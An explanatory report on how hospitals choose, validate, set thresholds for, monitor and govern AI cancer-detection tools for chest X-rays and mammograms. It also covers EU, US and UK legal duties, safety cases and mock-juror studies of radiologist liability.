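Doctors, radiographers and nurses have to work with whichever tool their hospital has bought. Administrators make at least four decisions about that tool, and each requires different information.

| Decision | What the administrator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Whether to buy it | What problem it would solve, how accurate it is on patients like the hospital's own, and how much staff time it would take to install |
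| Which patients to use it on | Whom the developer tested it on, and whether it works worse for some groups |
| At what score it raises a flag | How many cancers it would miss, and how many extra reviews it would create, at each possible score |
| When to suspend it | What normal performance looks like, who is checking it, and how staff would work without it |

Researchers who have studied hospitals making these decisions found that administrators often lacked this information.

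### Buying chest AI in England

In 2023, a national fund gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks in England to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. The networks covered 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals. Ramsay and colleagues studied ten of the networks in 2024, through 51 interviews, 57 observations of meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. One of the other two networks was having too much trouble with its AI project to take part, so the study may understate the difficulties of introducing AI.

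Each network chose one tool for all its hospitals. A panel, which typically included radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors and IT specialists, scored between four and nine bids. Panel members reported that suppliers sent too much material, some of it too technical, which made it easier to miss important details. Some members doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. The bids were also poorly tailored to local hospitals. For example, suppliers' diagrams of how the software would connect to the hospitals' IT systems did not match the systems the network had described to them.

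Some networks asked each panel member to score only the criteria in their own field. This reduces the reading, but the panel could miss a problem that falls between two fields. For example, a radiologist might check the tool's accuracy and an IT manager might check its connections, while neither checks whether the AI result will arrive before the radiologist signs the report. A demonstration on the hospital's own imaging system, which the study identified as a possible aid, would be more likely to reveal such a problem.

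The ten networks chose only two of the 16 suppliers that bid. Most of the winning tools had scored highest on quality. Every panel also had to consider equity, but interviewees said this generally didn't change the choice, and some saw it as "box-ticking". Equity is also hard to score unless suppliers report accuracy separately for different patient groups.

Approval then began again at each trust, with its own forms and committees. Many trusts would not accept paperwork in another format. Some committees met rarely, which caused further delays. One trust sped up approval by having its clinical safety officer join a project meeting to go through the list of hazards. The national programme had expected hospitals to start using the tools in December 2023, but only 24 trusts were using them by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025.

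In *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Hennrich, Doctor and colleagues (2025) propose 11 measures to help physicians decide whether to adopt an AI imaging tool. They collected ideas from 19 papers and discussed them with five radiologists and nine AI specialists. The measures include practical training, evidence of a tool's medical and business value, and central expert panels, which could spare every network from working through the same technical documents. The study didn't test whether the measures lead to better choices. One suggestion, marketing campaigns to increase trust in AI, could make physicians more likely to adopt a tool without making them better informed.

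### Seven products on the same X-rays

Products sold for the same task can perform very differently. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Tools Show Wide Accuracy Gap in UK Study* reports that Maiter and colleagues (2026) ran seven commercial tools on chest X-rays from 5,235 primary care patients at one UK centre. About 1.4% of the patients had visible lung cancer.

The tools' sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%, or from about 15 to 56 of the 72 cancers. One tool produced 10 more false positives than the radiologists' reports, and another produced 2,039 more. Three tools found more tumours than the radiologists had reported, and four found fewer. The tools also rarely flagged the same patients, so a hospital that switched products would send different people for review.

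A hospital probably would not have seen these differences in a supplier's summary, because each supplier can test its product on different images. A product can also be legally on sale without good published evidence. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 100 commercial AI tools, all with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European legal requirements. The study found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them, and only 18 had shown a tangible clinical impact.

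Some of the variation may come from the thresholds the tools used to flag patients. The AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold, ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Some tools were therefore better than others at ranking patients, but the AUC doesn't show how many cancers a tool would miss in use. A hospital needs accuracy figures for the threshold it plans to use.

The comparison doesn't show which tool every hospital should buy. It took place at one centre, with X-rays from 2020 and 2021, and it tested the tools without a radiologist. A hospital with different machines or patients might get a different ranking, so it needs to validate a tool locally. This usually starts with running the tool on the hospital's own past images and comparing the results with what later happened to those patients.

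Local validation needs a large number of images. Even with 5,235 patients, if a tool finds 56 of 72 cancers, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 86%. If only ten of those cancers were in patients under 50 and the tool found eight, the range for that group would be about 49% to 94%. Few hospitals could tell from their own records whether a tool works worse for a small group of patients. Several hospitals using the same tool could find out by pooling their results, which should be easier in England now that so many have bought from the same two suppliers.

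### Who decided which images showed cancer

An accuracy figure also depends on the reference labels, the answers counted as correct when the tool was tested. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports a field study of managers at a major US hospital who were evaluating five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. When the managers looked for reasons, they began to question the labels, which came from qualified experts but did not capture how experts deal with uncertainty in practice. For example, a radiologist who labels a single image for a developer may not have the earlier scans and medical history that she would normally consult.

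Suppose 100 patients have lung cancer and radiologists reported 80 of their X-rays as suspicious. An AI tool flags 72 of those 80, and 5 of the 20 that the radiologists missed. Its sensitivity is 90% (72 of 80) when measured against the radiologists' reports, but 77% (77 of 100) when measured against the patients' final diagnoses. The first figure leaves out the 20 cancers that the radiologists missed, which are the ones a hospital most needs help finding.

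Maiter and colleagues used a multidisciplinary team's diagnosis as their standard, which is much better than using a report on the same X-ray. The second phase of the English evaluation has a figure based on a weaker standard. One of the three researchers interviewed in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) says that the AI prioritised about 90% of the images found to be highly suspicious for cancer, at the hospitals where they could measure this. That does not mean it prioritised 90% of cancers. Administrators who see an accuracy figure should ask who labelled the images and whether those people knew the result of a biopsy or later follow-up.

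### Setting the alert threshold

Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year for GPs, and 140 of these patients have lung cancer. This is the 1.4% rate that *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* gives for X-rays requested in primary care. The hospital can set its AI tool to one of three thresholds, whose accuracy figures are invented for this example. The tool has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 96% at the high threshold, 80% and 90% at the medium one, and 90% and 80% at the low one.

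| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed by the tool | False flags | Flags per working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 91 | 49 | 394 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 112 | 28 | 986 | 4.4 |
| Low | 126 | 14 | 1,972 | 8.4 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 21 more cancers and adds 592 false flags, or about 28 for each extra cancer. Moving from medium to low catches another 14 cancers and adds 986 false flags, or about 70 for each one. Each further cancer takes more staff time to find than the last, and a hospital cannot decide where to stop by calculation.

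The decision depends partly on what happens after a flag. If the flag only moves an X-ray up the queue, a false one makes other patients wait a little longer. If it leads straight to a CT scan, a false flag also exposes the patient to radiation and causes anxiety. The decision depends just as much on what happens to patients who aren't flagged. In the English programme, staff still read every X-ray, so a radiologist might find many of the 28 cancers that the tool missed at the medium threshold, though perhaps later. If a hospital stopped reading unflagged X-rays, those 28 patients would probably be told that their X-rays were normal.

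A hospital can also choose a threshold based on the number of flags its staff can handle. SHTG's *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2024), a Scottish health technology assessment, describes a 12-month evaluation in which NHS Grampian calibrated its AI to match the capacity of its patient pathway. The evaluation indicated that the new pathway, which included the AI, could shorten the wait for a CT scan. In the example above, a team that could promptly review five flagged X-rays a day would choose the medium threshold. This prevents a backlog, but staffing then determines how many cancers the tool misses. Whoever approves the threshold should see both the number of flags and the number of missed cancers, because the hospital might decide to hire another reader.

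Many chest X-ray tools look for several abnormalities, so the hospital must also choose which ones count as urgent. *Systematic prioritisation* notes that published approaches have usually relied on expert judgement to make this choice and have considered only a few findings. If a hospital marks too many findings as urgent, too many X-rays will move to the front of the queue, whatever score it requires for each finding.

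### Introducing a tool in Brisbane

In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues studied a public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, that introduced a commercial AI tool for chest CT scans. They held 43 interviews with radiologists, trainee radiologists and radiographers: 16 in the year before the tool arrived, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 in the year after it.

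Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and reported good experiences, but the wider rollout went badly. One trainee radiologist remembered a single meeting to announce the tool and no real training. The trainee said the software "just gives you pictures with circles" and was unsure what they were for. A radiographer said nobody had told most of the radiographers about the tool.

The complaints were mostly about clutter, false alarms and timing, which a heatmap would not have solved. One consultant objected that the tool had circled faeces in the bowel. Another held back finished reports for hours in case an AI result arrived after signing. A heatmap also would not have helped when results were unavailable, which can be dangerous if staff can't tell a scan in which the AI found nothing from one it never analysed.

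The researchers counted 56 barriers to using the tool before the rollout, 55 during it and 82 afterwards, but the last stage also had the most interviews. Per interview, they counted 3.5 barriers before, 6.1 during and 4.6 after, while the number of things that helped rose from 1.1 to 1.6 and then 1.8. This suggests that the rollout was the hardest period, although the researchers mostly spoke to different people at each stage.

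A year later, some radiologists used the tool as a second check after reading the scan themselves, while others ignored it. Naicker and colleagues concluded that early false alarms had damaged trust, and that the damage lasted even after the software improved. They recommend first running a tool in "shadow mode", in which it analyses new scans but its results don't affect patient care. This lets a hospital find false alarms and missing results before they reach radiologists. Some English hospitals also used shadow mode first.

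In most of the English networks, suppliers trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. Sessions covered the marks on the image, a bar showing the AI's confidence, and how to record agreement or disagreement with the AI. They did not address senior clinicians' worries about who would be accountable if a condition was missed. One site's imaging system could not limit the AI results to trained staff, so the site decided to keep a training log. Staff there recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department.

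### Checking whether a tool still works

An AI tool that passes its first tests can get worse later, a problem called drift. Cairns and colleagues list changes in scanning methods, patient mix and season as possible causes. A radiologist who sees one flag at a time can't easily notice drift, so somebody needs to look at the totals.

Hospitals have not agreed on who should monitor an AI tool's performance. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people in the US and UK, most of them radiologists, radiation oncologists or researchers. Almost all thought that the clinician who uses an AI tool is ultimately responsible for what happens to the patient, but they were unsure who should monitor it. One US radiologist described a department realising that it had five tools and was "not really tracking quality for any of these". Nearly all the US participants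 worked at academic medical centres, which tend to be well resourced, so monitoring in other hospitals may be worse.

Some participants oversaw AI as volunteers, so the monitoring may end when they change jobs. Participants wanted more centralised monitoring, but also local checks suited to each hospital's patients.

Cairns and colleagues describe a permanent board that assesses AI products at Leeds Teaching Hospitals, a large NHS trust. Its members include radiologists, radiographers, scientists, IT and governance staff, and managers. The board meets monthly and works with a group of ten patients and members of the public. It scores products on a standard form and records its reasons so that the trust still has them after staff leave. The trust has also built a "sandbox", a separate system for testing products on past images without affecting patient care.

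The trust is installing software to track how its chest X-ray tools perform over time and in different groups of patients. It has not yet decided what level of performance would be unacceptable, and Cairns and colleagues note that there is no consensus on such limits. Their paper, which is the hospital's own account of its system, shows that a busy hospital can run a board like this, but it doesn't measure whether patients are safer as a result.

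The English evaluation found that monitoring was difficult even with national funding. To receive the money, trusts had to supply baseline figures from before the AI arrived, which a hospital needs to tell whether a tool has improved anything. Seven of the ten networks struggled to produce data quickly, often because the information was in separate systems. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, found that eight networks had submitted baseline figures, which the researchers checked for inconsistencies and gaps.

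In the second phase, the researchers studied what happened after hospitals began using the tools. Nuffield Trust reports that some trusts followed up more patients after introducing AI and others followed up fewer, for unclear reasons. Results were better where there was no serious shortage of CT capacity. Costs fell slightly overall, and the improvement in health was negligible. Many trusts were poorly equipped to measure these effects, and the fund had apparently not considered this when choosing them.

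Average hospitals may be even less prepared, because the plan for the second phase required the three trusts for detailed study to be likely to supply usable data (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*). The government has since pledged another £20 million to spread X-ray AI across the NHS by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*).

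Counting a tool's flags can reveal a problem much sooner than tracking the cancers it misses. At the medium threshold in the earlier example, the tool raises about 21 flags a week and misses two or three cancers a month. If a new X-ray machine cut the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 60%, the tool would miss four or five a month. The hospital might not learn of those cancers until much later, and it would need many months of data to be sure of the change. But if the new machine also halved the number of flags, somebody counting them would notice within a few weeks. A fall in flags is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the tool is failing, because GPs may have referred healthier patients.

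### A one-page account for administrators

The Dutch clinicians in Mingels's interviews liked the first page of Model Facts, a short fact sheet about a model. An administrator could use a similar sheet, but a developer could complete only part of it, and the hospital would have to add its own results and rules. This example uses the invented chest X-ray tool from earlier.

| Item | Example entry | What supports including it |
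|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults referred by GPs for a chest X-ray. The tool moves suspicious images up the queue. An unflagged X-ray may still show cancer. | Interviews with staff |
| Evidence | One published comparison of the tool without radiologists. No trial of its effect on patients. | Studies of products on the market |
| Subgroup results | Flagged 28 of 34 cancers in women and 28 of 36 in men. Too few patients under 50 to judge. | Studies of accuracy, plus expert advice on which groups to check |
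| Local results | In 5,000 past X-rays, flagged 56 of 70 cancers (margin of error 69–88%) and 493 people without cancer. | Studies of accuracy |
| Software version | Version 3.2, tested here in March. The supplier must announce any update. | Mainly expert advice |
| Override rates | Readers dismissed 88% of flags. A second reader checked 50 dismissals and disagreed with one. | Mainly expert advice |
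| Drift checks | Expect about 21 flags a week. Investigate if there are fewer than 12 or more than 30. | Evidence that performance varies, plus expert advice on what to check |
| Stopping rule | The lead radiologist can switch the tool off at once. Staff then read X-rays in order of clinical urgency. | Expert advice |

None of these studies tested whether administrators make better decisions with such a page. The case for including local results is the strongest, because the seven lung tools differed so much on the same X-rays and the mammography tool described earlier scored cancers lower on some machines than on others. The intended use is also worth stating, because the Brisbane trainee didn't know what the circles were for and Dutch researchers had applied a breast cancer model to decisions it wasn't designed for.

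Override rates are easy to misread. In a large trial reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that the AI and the radiology report disagreed on 30.3% of chest X-rays. A hospital could not tell from such a figure whether the software or the readers were usually wrong. In the invented example, about 90% of flags are false, so readers may be right to dismiss 88% of them, as in the earlier mammogram illustration. The page includes a check on a sample of dismissals in case readers are dismissing the wrong flags.

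There is also no established limit at which a hospital should stop using a tool. In the example, with an average of 21 flags a week, chance alone would produce weekly counts from roughly 12 to 30. A hospital that suspended the tool whenever the count left that range would sometimes switch it off when it was working normally. It makes more sense to investigate an unusual week and suspend the tool if the investigation finds a fault, or if the change continues and nobody can explain it.

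The page should name the person who can make that decision, because a committee that meets once a month may be too slow. It should also describe what staff will do the next morning. Nuffield Trust reports that one English trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt, a problem that accuracy checks would not have revealed in advance.

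## Legal duties, safety cases and liability

Suppliers must by law give hospitals some of the facts that belong in a one-page account, such as a tool's intended use and accuracy. The main rules in the EU, the US and the UK mostly require manufacturers to inform hospitals and hospitals to prepare their staff. None of them specifically requires cancer-detection software to give a reason for each flag. The EU's most detailed duties do not apply yet, and one set of US duties is about to end.

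| Place | Rule | Who must do what | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer gives users instructions | Binding |
| EU | AI Act, Article 4 | Hospital helps its staff understand AI | Binding |
| EU | AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Manufacturer informs the hospital, which appoints trained staff to oversee the tool | Binding from 2 August 2028 |
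| US | FDA labelling rules | Manufacturer informs users | Binding |
| US | Disclosure rule for health-record software | Software developer informs users | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| England | DCB0129 | Manufacturer writes a safety case | Binding |
| England | DCB0160 | Hospital writes its own safety case | Binding |
| US, UK and Canada | Transparency principles for AI devices | Manufacturer informs users, patients and others | Guidance |

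### The EU

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Cancer-detection software generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that both the AI Act and medical device law still apply to such devices, although some in the industry had hoped that amendments in 2026 would leave them under medical device law alone.

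The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to two dates. The duties apply from December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring. They apply from August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, including mammography tools.

From then on, the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the manufacturer to design the tool so that a hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but they must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation techniques among the ways to meet Article 13. A manufacturer could arguably also meet it with a plain score, if the instructions explained what the score meant and how often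 it was wrong.

Article 14 also requires the manufacturer to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both requirements depend on trained people being able to catch the tool's errors, which experiments would have to test.

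Article 4 of the EU AI Act already requires hospitals to support their staff's "AI literacy". The European Union weakened this duty in 2026, so hospitals no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to supply instructions that state a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks.

Many tools will be exempt from the new duties even after August 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a mammography tool in 2029 that never had to comply with Article 13. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which may help publicly run hospitals. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to delay redesigning a tool, even when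 a new design would be better.

The European Commission can limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including those on transparency and oversight, where device law already protects people well enough. It must specify these cases by August 2027. Manufacturers are still waiting for most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. As of its October 2026 update, the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) listed only the standard on quality management as ready.

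Patients get little from the EU AI Act's right to an explanation. Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets people ask what role an AI system played in a decision that seriously affected them, but only if the system is on the Annex III list, which includes emergency patient triage but not cancer detection.

AlgoSoc points to a separate right under EU data protection law to an explanation of decisions that software makes alone. A radiologist's decision to recall a woman would not normally qualify. A score that determines whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram is a harder case. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient could try the same argument about a mammogram score, but would also have to show that losing the second reader affected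 her significantly.

### The United States

In the US, software that analyses medical images is a medical device, even if it explains its recommendations well. A 2016 law removed some decision-support software from the FDA's control, and National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* describes how the agency interpreted the exemption in 2022. To qualify, software must not process or analyse medical images, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

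Under the second condition, a program that suggests follow-up tests from a patient's written record may fall outside FDA regulation partly because it shows which guideline it applied. A mammography tool that explained its recommendations equally well would still fail the first condition because it analyzes images. Congress wrote that condition into the law, so the FDA cannot remove it by changing its guidance.

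FDA rules for software that detects and characterises lesions require manufacturers to state in the labelling the intended patients and users, how to read images with the software, which imaging equipment it works with, and when it may fail. The labelling must also summarise the manufacturer's performance tests, including results for different kinds of patients and equipment. This information is mostly about the system in general, so it would help a hospital manager more than a radiologist reading a particular image.

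The FDA's advice on transparency goes further but is not binding. In 2024, the FDA published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with the Canadian and British regulators. The document recommends telling each audience about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". The regulators evidently expected that nobody would be able to explain the logic of some devices.

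A separate US rule covers health-record software certified under a voluntary scheme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). More than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to National Law Review. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists these facts, which include who funded the tool's development, which patients it is for, and whether it should inform, augment or replace a clinician's judgment.

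In October 2026, ONC issued a rule called HTI-5 that abolishes this requirement, effective 28 December 2026 according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC found clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules.

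A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams. This is a good objection, because clinicians' bedside habits are weak evidence of whether a committee needs the same facts before buying a tool.

The change matters less for cancer detection than for other uses of AI. Arnold & Porter's *ONC Final Rule Focuses on AI and Algorithm Transparency* (2024) notes that the disclosure rule could cover a tool that predicts whether an image contains a malignant tumour. But the rule applied to tools that came with the certified software, so a hospital that bought a mammography tool directly from its maker had to rely on the FDA's labelling rules, which are still in force. The loss is greater for a tool such as a cancer-risk score inside the health record, because many such tools never go through FDA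 review. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and request them again with every update.

### The United Kingdom

England's rules focus more on who has considered how the software could harm someone than on what it displays. Two NHS standards cover health IT, including AI. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. The government issued them under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and the NHS treats them as mandatory.

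Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer signs off a clinical safety case and oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm patients and what the organisation is doing about each one. A hospital can't just file the manufacturer's safety case, because the manufacturer doesn't know how many radiologists work at the hospital or which scanners it uses.

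Neither standard requires explanations of individual outputs. But if a hospital relies on heatmaps to prevent harm, it has to justify that in its safety case.

The tool must also comply with medical device law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. The MHRA's advice on transparency, in the 2024 principles it wrote with the FDA, is guidance rather than law.

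### A safety case for a mammography tool

A safety case states a claim, then gives reasons to believe it. Here is a short one for an invented English screening service.

The top claim is that version 3.2 of the tool, used as a third reader, is acceptably safe in this service. The claim can be tested only if "acceptably safe" is defined. This service defines it as finding at least as many cancers as before, with no more than 20 extra recalls of healthy women for each extra cancer found.

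The context sets out the conditions under which the claim holds. The service screens women in the national age range using two models of scanner. Two radiologists record their opinions before seeing the AI's output. An examination goes to a consensus meeting if either radiologist or the AI flags it.

| Hazard | How it could cause harm | Control | Evidence | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Radiologists read less carefully because they expect the tool to catch what they miss. | They lock in their opinions before seeing the output. | A comparison of what the radiologists found unaided before and after the tool arrived | Each radiologist's own detection rate, and interval cancers |
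| False alarm | Healthy women have needless tests, and the meeting has less time for each case. | The service sets a threshold that the meeting can cope with. | A test on the service's own past mammograms | Weekly flags, recall rate and positive predictive value |
| Over-reliance | The meeting recalls a woman only because the tool flagged her, or dismisses a radiologist's suspicion because it did not. | The meeting discusses the image before it looks at the AI's score. | A reader study that includes wrong AI advice | A regular second review of some accepted and some dismissed flags |

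In this service, a cancer that the tool misses does no direct harm, because two radiologists still read every mammogram. The danger is that the tool changes how they read. If the tool replaced one of the radiologists, its misses would matter much more, and the evidence in the table would no longer be enough. In the German study described earlier, the software missed 13 cancers that radiologists had caught. A safety case for using the tool as a third reader is therefore not enough to justify using the same software as a second reader.

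The easiest mistake to make in a safety case is to assume that the radiologist and the tool miss cancers independently. If each misses 20% of cancers and their misses are independent, both will miss the same cancer only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if both tend to miss cancers in dense breasts, they could miss the same ones, up to the full 20%. In a service that finds 60 cancers a year, that would mean 12 missed cancers instead of two or three. The hospital has to use its own past cases to measure how often both miss the same cancer.

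A safety case also needs evidence for the control "the radiologist will notice", which is tempting to list beside every hazard. The evidence should show whether radiologists notice the tool's errors when they are tired and the tool is usually right.

### Where an explanation counts as evidence

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022), Yan Jia, John McDermid, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli examined how explanations fit into a safety argument. Their example was a model that helps doctors decide when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. They used explanation methods to produce evidence about the model for the argument, and concluded that the methods are valuable but can't assure safety by themselves.

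The same reasoning applies to mammograms. Suppose a manufacturer trained its tool partly on images from an assessment clinic, where the scanner prints a label in the corner of each image. Women reach that clinic only after a suspicious screening result, so images with the label show cancer far more often than other images. The model could learn to raise its score whenever the label appears. It would look accurate when tested on images from the same hospitals, but could fail at a hospital whose scanner prints no label.

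A heatmap could reveal this. If it highlights the corner on several test images, the claim that the score depends on breast tissue is seriously in doubt. The safety officer can then ask the manufacturer to cover the label and rerun the images. If the scores drop, the model was using the label, a fault that the accuracy figures did not show.

Heatmaps are much better at refuting a safety claim than at supporting one. Suppose the manufacturer checks 300 heatmaps and none highlights the scanner label in the corner of the image. Even if heatmaps always revealed when the model relied on the label, this fault could still affect up to about 1% of images (3/300, by a standard rule for 95% confidence), or 100 women in every 10,000. The heatmaps might also miss the problem, because a model can recognise a scanner from the contrast of the whole image, which would leave no hot spot in the corner.

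A heatmap that radiologists see while reading a scan serves as a risk control in the safety case, like the rule that they record their own opinion first. The hospital therefore needs evidence that the heatmap helps radiologists, not just that it is faithful to the model. The hospital should also consider whether the heatmap is a hazard, since a bright patch might make a wrong flag more convincing.

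### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Safety cases are meant to prevent harm, but a radiologist may worry more about being sued afterwards. If a radiologist dismisses a flag from the AI and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can point out in court that the AI's finding was correct.

In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. An AI tool had also missed it in some versions of the case and had flagged it in others. Some participants also learned how often the tool was wrong. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* gives the main figures.

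| Version of the brain-bleed case | Jurors who found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half of its flags were wrong | 48.8% |

For lung cancer, 78.7% of participants found the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged the abnormality, compared with 63.5% when it had not. If the groups were equal in size, about 130 people read each version, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 26 percentage points, around the observed 15. This suggests that the AI's flag made participants more likely to find the radiologist liable, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

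An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave no clear legal protection. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that jurors were as likely to side with the radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality as when there was no AI. For a radiologist who misses something, adding the tool therefore mostly creates a new way to lose a lawsuit. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something AI correctly finds "could be worse" than missing it without AI.

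An earlier experiment had a similar result. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, one of the researchers describes asking US adults to judge a doctor who chose a dose of chemotherapy. They judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice, particularly when the advice was for standard care, even if the decision was wrong and harmed the patient.

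### Why this could push clinicians towards agreement

In the earlier illustration, the radiologist dismissed 102 flags, two of them on women with cancer. Recalling all 102 women would find two more cancers but would also mean 100 needless recalls. A screening service might reasonably decide, on medical grounds, that this is not worthwhile. But the radiologist risks a lawsuit over the two missed cancers and is much less likely to face one over the 100 recalls. A radiologist who thought only about liability would accept every flag, which would make the consensus meeting pointless.

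The legal pressure to defer to the software applies mainly when it flags a mammogram. A radiologist who sees something suspicious on an unflagged mammogram has little legal reason to defer, because the absence of a flag offered no clear protection in Bernstein's experiment.

Telling jurors about error rates could reduce the pressure, but the choice of rate matters. The jurors heard that half of the tool's flags were wrong. A defence lawyer could accurately say that in the German screening study, more than 90% of the software's flags were wrong. The patient's lawyer could answer, just as accurately, with the invented screening example, in which 24% of flagged women had cancer compared with 0.6% of all women, so a flag meant 40 times the usual risk.

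How a radiologist uses AI also affects how jurors judge a missed finding. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a second experiment, in which 282 people acting as jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist had either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it twice, first without the AI and then with it. After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading.

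Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability. Screening programmes and hospitals that make staff record an opinion first, mainly to keep it independent, may therefore also get some legal protection. In the experiment, the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, but jurors were more forgiving of one who had looked twice. The result doesn't show that a second reading catches more bleeds.

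These results are a better guide to people's first reactions than to verdicts. The participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. In England, a judge decides negligence claims without a jury and asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. Neither of Bernstein's experiments varied whether the AI explained its flag. A clear explanation might make a radiologist who dismissed the flag look more careless, while an obviously implausible one might help the defence.

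Manufacturers can be liable too, and the lack of an explanation may count against them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the patient shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that can't work out why its tool missed a cancer may struggle to rebut that presumption.

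### Records

Some hospitals, such as those in the English chest programme, already ask staff to record whether they agree with the AI. For a legal dispute, the most useful additions to that record are the time the radiologist locked in an opinion, the software version and threshold in use that day, and the tool's local error rates, which the hospital would need to tell a court how often the tool's flags were wrong.

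Nonalgorithmic also recommends recording how often staff reverse the AI and how long each review takes. It cites a US government pilot that used AI to review requests for Medicare treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Records of the final decisions alone would not have shown the effect of the human review.

Hospitals need to keep an AI tool's automatic logs for longer than the AI Act will require. Article 26 sets a minimum of six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A woman in England waits three years between screens, so an interval cancer could appear long after a hospital had deleted the log of what the AI flagged.

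The design of the record can favour agreement with the AI. If radiologists must type a reason to dismiss a flag but can accept one with a single click, accepting is quicker, and every dismissal leaves a document that a lawyer could use. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the shortcut and show whether radiologists who accepted a flag had seen something suspicious themselves.

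## Experiments on trust, acceptance and diagnostic accuracy

An explanation may make staff more willing to accept an AI tool's advice, whether or not the advice is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, with 861 participants in total, in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. Most tested heatmaps or similar overlays, and the median study had only ten participants.

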